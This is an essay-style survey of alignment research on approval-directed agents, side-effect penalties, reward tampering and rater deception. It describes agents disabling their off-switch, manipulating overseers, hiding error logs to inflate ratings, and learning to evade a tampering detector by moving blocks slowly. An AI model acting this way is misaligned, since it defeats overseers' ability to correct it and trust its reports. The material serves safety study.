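Another approach is to compare what an agent did with what its user authorized. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. Each task came with a list of changes the user had permitted, and a program checked every change the agent made against the list. The agent made an unauthorized change in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. Among runs that passed the check for completing the task, the rate was 12.8%, or 4.1% when ambiguous requests were excluded.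 An example of an ambiguous request is "forward Alice's email" when there are two. The agent was supposed to respond to these requests with a question, so any change counted as unauthorized. This test is closer to the approval-time standard, since it doesn't require guessing what would otherwise have happened or waiting for results. For the same reason, it doesn't measure harm. An agent could pass despite sending an authorized email that does a lot of damage, or fail because it added a harmless calendar entry without authorization.

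### Side effects and what "doing nothing" means

Researchers on AI side effects had already found that a poorly chosen baseline can teach a system bad habits. Their aim was to stop a robot from, say, breaking a vase on its way across a room without having to list everything it mustn't break. The usual method subtracts a penalty from the reward at each step:

total reward = task reward − β × (distance between the current state and the baseline state).

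Here β sets the strength of the penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared three baselines in small grid worlds, scoring desired behaviour as 1 and undesired behaviour as 0.

The first baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. It causes *interference* because it penalizes the agent for changes that people make. In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state, so the agent takes the plate off the belt. Two of the three distance measures that Krakovna and colleagues tried with this baseline scored 0 in this grid world. A calendar assistant with the same penalty would have a reason to stop people from cancelling their own meetings.

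The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. With this baseline, the agent has no reason to stop the customer from eating the sushi, since the customer eats it in that world too, but the baseline can cause *offsetting*. In another grid world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so it counts as a deviation as long as it stays intact. The agent therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt.

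*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced *stepwise inaction* to prevent this. At each step, it compares the world with how it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. But a comparison made immediately after an action does not capture *delayed effects*. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline.

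Turner and colleagues measure distance by how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, which can be random. In one of their tests, the agent will be switched off unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Under the stepwise baseline, disabling the switch at the first step brings only a small penalty, because an agent that waits can still disable it at the next step. In a simplified calculation with their usual discount factor of 0.996, the penalty is 1, whereas it would be 250 if the action were compared with being switched off. The version of their agent that looked only one step ahead failed this test. The remedy is to simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, both with the action and without it. Turner and colleagues simulated up to nine steps, and Krakovna and colleagues extended the comparison to all later steps, giving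 distant ones less weight. With that change, stepwise inaction scored well on both the sushi and vase tests.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that doing nothing is not safe for a system driving on a motorway. Krakovna and colleagues had earlier made the related point that if the car would crash without the agent, the agent gets no extra penalty for spilling coffee in it. Offsetting is also sometimes desirable. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again before the wind knocks over a vase. With stepwise inaction and simulated futures, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and gets no credit for closing it. Lindner and colleagues conclude that existing baselines either remove all offsetting or allow undesirable offsetting along with the desirable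 kind. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still uses this approach, building on Turner's penalty, which also needs a designated baseline action.

### Choosing the date

Suppose an assistant gives a programmer a quick fix that saves 10 hours today compared with a careful repair, but adds two hours of maintenance every month. The programmer is 4 hours ahead after three months, level after five, and 14 hours behind after a year. All of these figures are correct, so anyone who picks the date after seeing them can choose whether the quick fix looks better or worse than the careful repair. It is safer to set the date in advance.

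Technology companies face this problem whenever they test a new feature on some of their users. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), a study at Netflix, says that short-term and long-term effects often differ substantially because novelty wears off, users get tired or the feature works like clickbait. Firms nevertheless measure effects early. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, defines a "short-run effect" as one measured after seven days or the length of a typical experiment, and "long-run" as a longer period that depends on the context.

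Waiting also has drawbacks. The developer can't correct the system in the meantime, and the results may describe a model that nobody uses any more. The Netflix study found that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, running more and shorter tests was worth the loss in reliability. That conclusion is about features that a company can easily withdraw, and it would be much weaker for medical advice.

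### Estimating late results from early ones

The *surrogate index* is a way to estimate long-term results without waiting for them. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, developed it for policies such as job training, whose effects on earnings take years to appear. It has three steps:

1. In older data that include both early and late results, learn to predict the late result from several early ones.
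2. Run the new experiment for a short time and use the early results to predict each participant's late result.
3. Compare the average prediction for people who received the treatment with the average for those who didn't.

In a job-training experiment in California, employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the actual nine-year results. Predictions of long-term results can be more precise than the results themselves because they leave out variation unrelated to the treatment.

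The key assumption, *surrogacy*, is that once the early measures and the person's background are known, knowing whether they received the treatment does not help predict the late result. This means the treatment has no long-term effect that bypasses the early measures. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists two further assumptions. The first is that nothing unmeasured influences both who gets the treatment and how they do, which random assignment ensures. The second is that early results predict late ones in the same way in the old data and the new experiment.

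This could go wrong with an AI adviser. Suppose that, with an old assistant, users who were satisfied after a week had gained 100 on average after a year, and dissatisfied users had gained 20. A new assistant raises the share of satisfied users from 50% to 70%, so the index predicts an average improvement of 0.2 × 80 = 16. But if the new assistant pleases people by overstating how good their plans are, the extra satisfaction won't bring the usual gains, and the predicted improvement may never happen. Using the index would then amount to judging the assistant by users' approval, measured a week later.

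Unmeasured differences between users can also make early measures misleading. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a change could increase short-term engagement while reducing the number of people who stay, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*. The best protection is to wait for the real results in at least some cases. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) did this by tracking revenue for 18 months. After the first month, the index's estimates of the effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. Choosing whom to target using only revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy. Early measures can therefore help predict later results even where they make poor goals, at least while the past relationship between early and later results holds.

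### The far future

Measuring later captures more consequences, though never all of them. The philosopher James Lenman used this limit to attack consequentialism. According to *Clues for Consequentialists* (Burch-Brown, 2014), he argued that people are hopelessly ignorant of most of the consequences of their actions, so consequences give them little reason to choose one action over another.

The problem affects even trivial acts. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves imagines stopping to help an old lady across the road. This delays both people slightly, which delays others, and some of them will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few seconds almost certainly changes which child they conceive, and so everything that child later does. These effects do not fade with time, because the number of people affected grows with each generation.

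Greaves also rejects the idea that good and bad effects cancel out. If an act has n independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1, the typical distance of their total from zero grows with the square root of n. With 10,000 such effects, that distance averages about 80, far more than a foreseeable benefit of 1. Greaves accepts that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will actually have better consequences than another over all time.

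Her defence of consequentialism relies on expected value instead. Helping the old lady might lead to a tyrant's birth, but so might walking past, and there is no reason to think one more likely to do so than the other. The unknown effects therefore add nothing to the difference in expected value between the two acts, which depends only on the foreseeable benefit. Lenman objects that this argument needs a *principle of indifference*, which gives possibilities equal probability when the evidence doesn't favour any of them, and that the principle is false. It leads to contradictions if applied everywhere. Someone who knows nothing about a book's colour could give "red" a probability of one half, because the book is either red or not red, or one in ten, because red is one of ten colours. Greaves thinks a restricted version is still clearly right in cases like the old lady's. *Consequentialism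 and Cluelessness* gives the more modest reply that nobody needs such a principle to keep an estimate of "one life saved" until someone gives a reason to change it.

These replies work for expected value but not for an outcome standard with no end date, which depends on actual consequences. Greaves concedes that those are unknowable, so anyone who uses the outcome standard has to set a date and accept that the verdict covers only what happened by then.

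Burch-Brown thinks Lenman is too pessimistic, because there is good statistical evidence about how certain patterns of action tend to turn out. Averaging over many cases does help, but it needs a lot of data. If distant effects add random noise with a standard deviation of 100, about 40,000 independent cases are needed before an average benefit of 1 is twice its standard error. A training signal based on very late results would be mostly noise, even if someone could collect them.

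Greaves calls a case *complex* when there are specific reasons to expect large distant effects in both directions. These cases are harder, and *The Cluelessness Objection*, an overview of the debate, notes that her reply doesn't resolve them. For example, an assistant that drafts a student's essays might weaken the student's writing for life, or free up time for something more valuable. These possibilities aren't symmetrical like the old lady's, so indifference gives no reason to ignore them, and there is no agreed way to weigh them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the line between simple and complex cases doesn't hold. If that is right, even the simple cases are less secure than Greaves believes.

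## Approval-directed agents: the proposal and the arguments over it

An overseer who judges an action by its consequences needs a baseline to compare them with and a date on which to judge them, and may get the result too late to use it. In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later worked at OpenAI, proposed agents that need neither a baseline nor a date because they choose each action according to how their overseer would rate it. He called these agents *approval-directed*, in contrast to *goal-directed* agents, which choose actions for the results they expect.

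His essay on Arbital imagines an agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur chooses what to do in three steps:

1. It considers each available action.
2. It estimates the rating, from 0 to 1, that Hugh would give the action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think.
3. It takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Suppose Arthur has drafted a reply to a customer's complaint. It estimates a 70% chance that Hugh would rate sending the reply at 0.9 and a 30% chance that he would rate it at 0.2. The expected rating is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. If Hugh would certainly rate checking with him first at 0.75, Arthur does that instead.

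Hugh actually rates few of these actions, so he can oversee many agents at once. The imagined Hugh can also have powerful computers, assistants or the benefit of hindsight. Christiano's standard therefore differs from the approval-time standard, which takes the principal's opinion as it is. A shopper who likes a false claim about a television might reject it after two hours of checking. Christiano is wary of imagining much longer reflection, because Hugh might end up with different priorities or convinced that he lives in a simulation.

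Christiano later used the term *act-based* for approval-directed agents and two similar kinds of agent. One does what the user would tell it to do, and the other infers and serves the user's short-term preferences. None of the three tries to work out what the user ultimately wants and then pursue it independently.

### The benefits and the main cost

Christiano expects an approval-directed agent to fail gracefully. If Hugh, the human overseer, is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur, the agent, will do mediocre work, and Hugh should soon notice. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, because people would stop it if they found out. Arthur also needs only a crude understanding of Hugh to predict that Hugh wouldn't approve of being killed.

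This seems too optimistic about careless raters. Arbital makes an exception for cases where Hugh deliberately approves of actions that conceal a mistake, but approval can have the same effect without being deliberate, as the false claim about 8K resolution showed.

Approval-direction also lets designers settle less in advance. If they give a goal-directed agent the wrong goal, or a bad theory of how to make decisions, it may never correct the mistake. Arthur, the approval-directed agent, does whatever its overseer, Hugh, would approve of at the time, which can include changing its own reasoning or helping to replace Hugh with a better overseer. Developers could therefore start with a simple agent and an ordinary overseer, and improve both together. This works only if the early overseers recognise real improvements. A bad replacement would have a motive to approve of whatever looked reasonable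 to Hugh, so that he didn't remove it. Christiano thinks, however, that a failed attempt to specify Hugh is more likely to produce something useless than a rival as intelligent as Hugh.

Rating actions also requires less wisdom than rating outcomes. Evaluating an entire future might require knowledge that humanity doesn't yet have, but Christiano argues that Hugh can evaluate an action knowing only what Arthur knows. If one of two boxes contains a diamond, Hugh only has to work out which box is more likely to contain it, given Arthur's evidence. In the terms used earlier, he is judging evidence-relative rightness.

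The main drawback is that Arthur acts only on ideas that look good to both him and Hugh, so the less capable of the two limits what Arthur can do. Arthur won't use an unusual but sound way to cut Hugh's tax bill if Hugh would still think it illegal after several hours of study. Arbital suggests several ways around this. Hugh could use Arthur's advice when making his ratings. He could also rate smaller decisions, such as which lines of play a chess program explores, instead of the move it chooses. If each of billions of small decisions received careful thought, the whole system could be much smarter than Hugh, though nobody could collect that many ratings from a real person.

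### The bridge example

Even a wise overseer can cause trouble by rating actions on the wrong scale. In an example from Arbital, Arthur is considering driving across a bridge. Arthur believes that the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. Suppose Hugh gives a rating of 1 to whichever action is best on the facts and 0 to the rest. Arthur then expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for taking a detour, so it crosses.

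The table compares this rule with Christiano's two remedies. The figures for the second remedy are based on the assumption that a collapse is 1,000 times as bad as a detour.

| How Hugh rates | Expected rating for crossing | Expected rating for the detour | Arthur's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the best action on the facts, 0 otherwise | 0.99 | 0.01 | cross |
| 1 for the best action on Arthur's evidence, 0 otherwise | 0 | 1 | detour |
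| By result: safe crossing 1, detour 0.999, collapse 0 | 0.99 | 0.999 | detour |
| By result, but with 0.9 for the detour | 0.99 | 0.9 | cross |

Christiano thinks Hugh should probably use both remedies. Rating on Arthur's evidence works only if Hugh knows what that evidence is. Rating by result avoids this problem but requires surprisingly precise numbers. Arthur takes the detour only if its rating is above 0.99, but a human rater would probably consider even 0.9 generous for an unnecessary detour.

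The first rule in the table ignores the size of a loss, as did the reward for naming the best drug in Jill's case. Arthur's mistake also depends on Hugh knowing more than Arthur. Giving overseers hindsight can therefore make an agent more reckless, unless their ratings reflect the size of a loss.

### Present and future raters

The timing of the rating also matters. An agent that maximizes a rating it will receive later can do so by working well or by changing the rater. Changing the rater is a form of *wireheading*, in which an agent takes control of the signal that is supposed to measure its success. *Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) explains approval-directed agents as one answer to this problem.

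In the simpler version, a program produces the reward signal. A standard reinforcement learning agent predicts its future reward, so it gains by interfering with whatever produces the reward. Demski calls this the "easy problem of wireheading". An *observation-utility agent* avoids it by scoring plans with its current scoring program. A plan to rewrite that program to always give the maximum score is rated poorly, because the current program measures something else, such as how many parcels the agent delivers.

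The "hard problem" arises when an agent's score depends on what people like, because the agent can then manipulate those people without altering its own program. Approval-directed agents address this by having humans judge individual actions, so that the agent never plans to maximize its total approval. Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, puts more weight on *which* human is judging. Hugh, the human judge, would be horrified now by a plan to brainwash him, even though he would be delighted with the result once brainwashed.

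An example with invented ratings shows how much this matters. Suppose that Arthur can either do its work or manipulate Hugh. Hugh would now rate work at 0.9 and manipulation at 0.1. After being manipulated, he would rate work at 0.2 and manipulation at 1.

| What the agent maximizes | Score for work | Score for manipulation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rating it receives after acting | 0.9 | 1 | manipulate |
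| The present Hugh's rating | 0.9 | 0.1 | work |
| Its forecast of Hugh's later rating, with a fixed probability p that someone will have manipulated him | 0.9 − 0.7p | 0.1 + 0.9p | work if p is below 0.5 |

The last row resembles a version described on Arbital, in which Arthur learns from examples and predicts the rating Hugh will later enter. Arthur has less reason to manipulate Hugh than the agent in the first row, because it doesn't treat its choice as changing the Hugh who will judge it. But Arthur has to predict its own behaviour, and if it considers manipulation likely, that prediction can be self-fulfilling. Christiano wouldn't use this version when the stakes are high. A safer design uses the rating Hugh would give the action if Arthur never took it. Researchers have since used causal diagrams to study such incentives to manipulate, under the name *reward tampering*.

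### Whether Arthur has goals after all

Arthur has to predict Hugh's ratings, and it may do that by pursuing goals. For example, it might run a calculation because the result will improve its prediction. Christiano replied on Arbital that Arthur's internal decisions could be approval-directed too, so that it runs the calculation because Hugh would approve of running it. Arthur can't choose every step this way, since predicting Hugh's approval itself takes computing steps. At some level, the program follows its instructions, or a rule of thumb that someone chose earlier. Christiano pointed out that goal-directed programs do the same, and nobody concludes that they lack goals.

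*Possibility of act-based agents*, IssaRice's collection of comments on the idea, records a more worrying version. The best way to predict a person may be to model them as someone who pursues goals. A detailed enough model might contain reasoning that pursues its own goals, and that reasoning could eventually overpower the approval-directed layer around it.

Much depends on how developers build the agent. Arbital presents a pessimistic view of searching among possible agents by testing only their behaviour, because an agent that wins approval in the tests may not seek it elsewhere. Similarly, evolution selected humans for having descendants, yet people don't reliably try to have as many as possible. Christiano later changed his mind and wrote that such a search could probably produce approval-directed agents. The question matters for today's language models because developers train them to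 improve a score rather than writing their internal reasoning by hand. Of the concerns he raises in the essay, Christiano thinks the possibility of internal goals is probably the most important to investigate. He guesses that the answer will depend on how AI develops.

### Searching for the overseer's mistakes

Choosing the action with the highest predicted rating favours actions whose ratings Arthur has overestimated. Suppose that Hugh would rate 10 actions at 0.5 each, and that Arthur's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest prediction will be about 0.15 too high on average. With 1,000 such actions, it will be about 0.32 too high. This error is harmless when the actions are equally good. But if Arthur greatly overestimates the ratings of a few dangerous ones, a wider search is more likely to find them. Better prediction doesn't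 help if the mistake is Hugh's, because Arthur will correctly predict the mistaken rating and act on it.

Christiano's answer again relies partly on internal approval. Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for actions that fool him, so an internally approval-directed Arthur wouldn't carry one out. One sceptic whom IssaRice quotes replies that this is hard to assess until someone specifies the mathematics that would replace taking the maximum. The sceptic seems right, because if Arthur chooses its internal steps by their predicted ratings, errors in those ratings can mislead it there too.

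The other reply that IssaRice reports is stronger. Arthur compares single actions instead of whole plans, so a trick that takes several steps works only if each step earns a high rating. With 10 possible actions at each of 10 steps, Arthur predicts 100 ratings, while an agent that compares whole plans chooses among 10 billion. The protection weakens as actions get larger. A single three-paragraph email has an enormous number of possible versions, and one of them might deceive Hugh by itself. MONA, a later training method based on the same restriction, has the same limit.

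Learning approval from examples brings another kind of error. Demski imagines training a system to recognise bridge-building from situations that people have labelled. The system might learn the intended idea, or it might learn "whatever people labelled as bridge-building". The second rule fits the training data at least as well as the first. Extra examples of fake bridges can't show which one the system learned, because people have to label those as well. Demski suggests asking people about invented worlds in which nobody is labelling anything. To do that, the system would have to explain its concepts in terms that people understand, which is itself a difficult problem.

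### Plans that Hugh cannot judge

An overseer who doesn't understand a plan may reject something valuable or approve something harmful. Christiano's main answer is to help the overseer. In *iterated distillation and amplification* (IDA), the training scheme he developed for this purpose, a person works with several copies of the current AI as assistants. Together they judge better than the person could alone, and developers train the next AI on their judgments. The person then repeats the process with copies of the new AI. Christiano hopes this will keep the overseer smarter than the agent in training, and so able to notice its mistakes.

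Approval still requires the overseer to do more forecasting. An agent that learns from results can send an email, wait for the response and then receive its score. Under approval, Hugh, the overseer, has to judge the email before anyone has answered it. If he does this by imagining the results and rating them, approval may seem to be just a less accurate way of measuring outcomes.

The mathematics partly supports this objection. Let M(s, a) be Hugh's approval of action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. Suppose that a long-term planner receives the reward

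R = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′),

where a′ ranges over the actions available in s′ and γ is the discount factor. The subtracted term cancels the planner's expected gain from the next step, so the total value of taking a comes to M(s, a). The planner therefore prefers exactly the actions that Hugh rates highest. Any behaviour that developers can specify with approval, they can also specify with a suitable reward.

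If approval is safer, it must be because the mistakes people make when using it are less dangerous. That is plausible for the boat-racing program mentioned earlier, since anyone watching would have disapproved of the endless circles. It is less plausible when nobody can see a plan's dangers. If Hugh wants berries and wrongly expects a harmless-looking plan to produce more of them, his approval will lead the agent to choose that plan, just as a reward for berries would.

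### Byrnes's restatement

Byrnes wants to keep the idea of approval-directed agents but drop IDA, which he doesn't think would work very well. He expects anything it produced to be too weak to matter much to the risks from superintelligent AI. Instead, he turns to human pride as an existing example of approval-directed behaviour.

In Byrnes's example, Alex takes pride in being honest because he greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's praise, and he could get it by deceiving Hugh about how honest he is. But while considering the plan, Alex imagines Hugh being appalled by it, so the plan feels bad to him now, even if he is sure it would succeed. Byrnes attributes this feeling to an innate drive he calls "Approval Reward", and suggests that a brain-like AI might have something similar.

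The example is evidence that an intelligent agent can care about approval without doing whatever it takes to get it, but much weaker evidence that this motive would reliably control an AI's behaviour. Byrnes admits that other motives may outweigh Alex's pride, in which case Alex will deceive Hugh anyway.

Byrnes offers no solution to two problems that Demski had raised. No person could inspect the billions or trillions of plans that a powerful AI might consider, so the AI needs a learned substitute for the overseer, and the substitute's judgments may come to differ from the overseer's. The substitute is also likely to lack whatever knowledge the overseer lacks. If the AI considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances" (a phrase Byrnes made up), a substitute that imitates someone who has never heard of them can't judge whether that is a good idea. Byrnes also says that he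 doesn't know whether pride suggests a way to build safe AI.

In the comments, one reader suggested that very intelligent people may prefer mathematics to philosophy or long-term strategy because others can check mathematical work more easily. If so, humans have the second problem too, and can't prove that it can be solved. Byrnes answered that his point was narrower and didn't require a competent supervisor. A physicist might take pride in acting as Jesus or a cartoon character would want, even though neither could evaluate string theory.

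The reader called this "fictional approval" and asked what would correct it if the imagined approval diverged from what was actually good. Byrnes replied that he had no plan for aligning AI and was studying pride to learn how such motives work. Another commenter wondered what would happen if an AI came to value its own copies' approval instead of people's.

As a partial remedy, Christiano's original essay advises that in high-stakes situations Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him directly, even when Arthur already knows what Hugh wants, so that Arthur will also ask when it only thinks it knows. Regular consultation could reveal where the imagined Hugh has drifted from the real one, but not a mistake that both of them make.

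## Formal analysis of incentives: influencing the judge or influencing the world

Christiano argued informally that an approval-directed agent would have little reason to manipulate its overseer. Researchers can now check such arguments by using a *causal influence diagram* to map how an agent's action could affect its score. The diagram has points joined by arrows that never form a loop. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the scores it tries to maximize, and circles for everything else. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides, and any other arrow means that one thing can directly affect another.

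*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that recommends posts and earns a point for each click. In the diagram, one path runs directly from the posts to the clicks, and another runs through the user's opinions, so the system may gain by changing them.

Suppose a user clicks on neutral posts 40% of the time. They click on political posts 30% of the time when calm and 50% when angry. Political posts make them angry, so the system will show political posts. If we kept the political post but swapped in the mood the user would have had after a neutral one, the click rate would fall from 50% to 30%. An agent has a *control incentive* over a variable if a swap like this changes its expected score, so the system has one over the user's mood.

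Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that a control incentive is possible only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the score. Even with such a chain, whether the incentive exists depends on the numbers in the model. If anger had no effect on clicking, for instance, the system would gain nothing by causing anger.

They also suggest breaking the chain by giving the system points for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts the *original* user would make. Political posts then score 30% and neutral posts 40%, so the system shows neutral posts. This works only if the model wasn't trained on data from users whom earlier posts had already influenced.

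### What each standard gives a system reason to influence

Under an approval objective, the advice affects the rater's beliefs, which then affect the rating. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) gives direct evidence of the second effect, from a human study in which changing what people believed about an agent's capabilities changed which behaviour they preferred.

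An outcome objective might instead score television advice by whether the set works after six months and whether the buyer is glad to own it. The advice can affect this score by influencing which set the buyer purchases, and therefore how well it works and what the records show. It can also affect the score by changing what the buyer later wants from a television. The system may therefore have a control incentive over the state of the world, which is the point of the objective, but also over the records and the buyer's later preferences.

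The number of later events on these chains depends on the training method's time horizon. *MONA* (2025) uses the same criterion to prove that its agents have no control incentive over later states and rewards.

### Reward tampering

*Reward tampering* means interfering with the process that produces the reward. It differs from exploiting a reward that the designers chose badly, as the boat-racing program did. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish tampering with the reward function, the program that turns information into a score, from tampering with the information that goes into it. A self-driving car that uses a GPS bug to appear to be at its destination tampers with the information. Researchers use the term *user tampering* when a system changes people's opinions or preferences to raise its score.

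*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that reward tampering gives a capable agent further dangerous goals. An agent that maximizes reward over the very long run would want to keep people from switching it off or repairing the reward, and it would have reason to behave well until it could stop them.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Meeting the user corrects this mistake. The agent can also change the reward for either object by stepping on a particular square. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent makes both objects rewarding and collects them all.

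Their first remedy resembles the observation-utility agent described earlier, which scores each plan with its current reward function. But if the agent expects its later self to follow a new function, it has a reason to protect the current one. In the grid, this agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Another version plans as if its current function would guide all its later actions, so it has no reason to avoid the correction and collects diamonds as intended.

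The proof for this second version assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's behaviour. That may be false if other people or programs can read the function. The agent might then rewrite the function to convince them that it will cooperate. The proof also assumes that rewards depend only on the state of the world.

Even when the reward function is protected from tampering, an agent may still be able to tamper with its inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest basing the reward on where the agent *believes* the diamonds are, since it knows the pictures are fake. The reward function must then interpret those beliefs correctly, which is hard when they are patterns of numbers inside a neural network.

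### Decoupled approval

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) leave the agent able to tamper but try to keep training from reinforcing it. At each step, the agent picks two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer about the other, and training uses only the overseer's answer.

Suppose doing the task deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to the agent's next rating. The agent currently picks each action half the time.

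| Training method | Average rating for the task | Average rating for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the action taken | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled approval | 1 + 5 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| Decoupled approval, if tampering raises only ratings of tampering | 1 | 5 |

Decoupling works in the second row because tampering inflates both ratings equally, and the proof depends on this. It fails for what Uesato and colleagues call "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise their own ratings. An email that persuades the overseer that such emails are excellent would be one, and it seems a fairly ordinary thing for an assistant to write. If tampering in the example were self-aggrandizing, training would favour it whenever the agent already picks it more than 10% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method can still work if such actions are rare enough.

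They tested it in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the agent's feedback, and the agent can push or throw those blocks.

| Training signal | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
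| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, which the agent cannot affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The detector had caught every case of tampering by an agent that wasn't trained against it. The agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Most of the improvement came from switching to approval, with the agent looking only one step ahead. Decoupling then lowered the rate to the 6% that occurred even without any incentive. But the "overseer" was a program trained on the true rewards, so it had a good estimate of each action's long-term value. Human raters would be less accurate, and decoupling makes their job harder because they have to judge actions the agent does not take.

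### Ignoring some of an action's effects

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalize these remedies. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are an example. A *path-specific objective* counts only the effects of an action that don't pass through the delicate part. To calculate it, designers score the action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have after some default action.

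In their example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1 and the short way is worth 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. If the objective treats the person as still standing on the path, pushing gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way. But if the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short way, and its objective gives it no reason to help the person out of the water.

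Decoupled approval and scoring plans with the current reward function are both special cases, in which the feedback process is the delicate part. All of these methods remove the incentive to influence something but don't prevent the influence. Farquhar and colleagues therefore have to assume *stability*, meaning that the delicate part is unlikely to be harmed as a side effect.

This assumption fails in one of their own experiments, which simulated a recommendation system whose users become more interested in whatever they see. The path-specific objective slowed but did not stop the drift in users' tastes, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed users' tastes somewhat.

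The method also requires someone to choose a default action, which brings back the problem of choosing a baseline. When effects unfold over more than one step, experiments alone can't separate those that pass through the delicate part from those that don't, so designers need a good simulator or further assumptions.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

An agent doesn't have to tamper with anything to exploit a rater who can't see all its work. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study this with an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log. They define two failures by comparison with the policy that is truly best:

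- *Deceptive inflation*: the assistant makes the rater overestimate its work more, and its apparent performance rises.
- *Overjustification*: the assistant makes the rater underestimate its work less, but its true performance falls.

In a simple numerical version of their examples, an installation succeeds 80% of the time. A success is worth 6, a visible failure −4, and skipping the installation 0. In the first task, the assistant can hide error messages, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because the user doesn't know to fix it. The rater thinks there is a 10% chance that a blank log means a hidden failure and a 90% chance that it means the assistant skipped the installation, so the rater scores a blank log at −0.6.

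In the second task, failures appear in the log, but a success normally leaves it blank. The rater thinks there is a 25% chance that a blank log means success and a 75% chance that the assistant skipped the job, so a blank log earns 1.5. The assistant can switch on detailed logging, which proves that an installation worked but lowers the value of a success by 1 because the user has to read the log.

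| Task | Policy | True average | Average to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors can be hidden | Install and show errors | 4 | 4 |
| | Install and hide errors | 3.6 | 4.68 |
| | Skip | 0 | −0.6 |
| Success is silent | Install with normal log | 4 | 0.4 |
| | Install with detailed log | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| | Skip | 0 | 1.5 |

Training on these ratings favours hiding errors in the first task (deceptive inflation) and detailed logging in the second (overjustification). In the first task, the assistant stops hiding errors if the rater is suspicious enough to think a blank log has more than a two-thirds chance of meaning a hidden failure. In the second, the assistant learns to install nothing at all if the rater is trusting enough to take a blank log to mean success more than about 53% of the time.

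Lang and colleagues prove that if ideal training on such ratings produces a policy worse than the truly best one, that policy must show at least one of the two failures. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log. It also assumes that raters make only random errors when comparing what they believe happened, and real raters are less reliable than that.

Developers who know what the rater infers from each log can try to correct for it. In four simulated tests where ordinary training chose the wrong policy, this correction found the right one in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant had suppressed error messages, so developers can't learn from the ratings that the user values the two cases differently.

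### Whether judging outcomes avoids manipulation

Judging the assistant by results would stop it from passing off a failed installation as successful if somebody later tried to use the software. This helps much less if the judge learns about the results from the system. Lang and colleagues imagine an AI that manages someone's assets and falsely tells the owner that their value is rising. A rating after a year would be no more reliable than one on the first day, unless the owner had bank statements that the AI couldn't alter.

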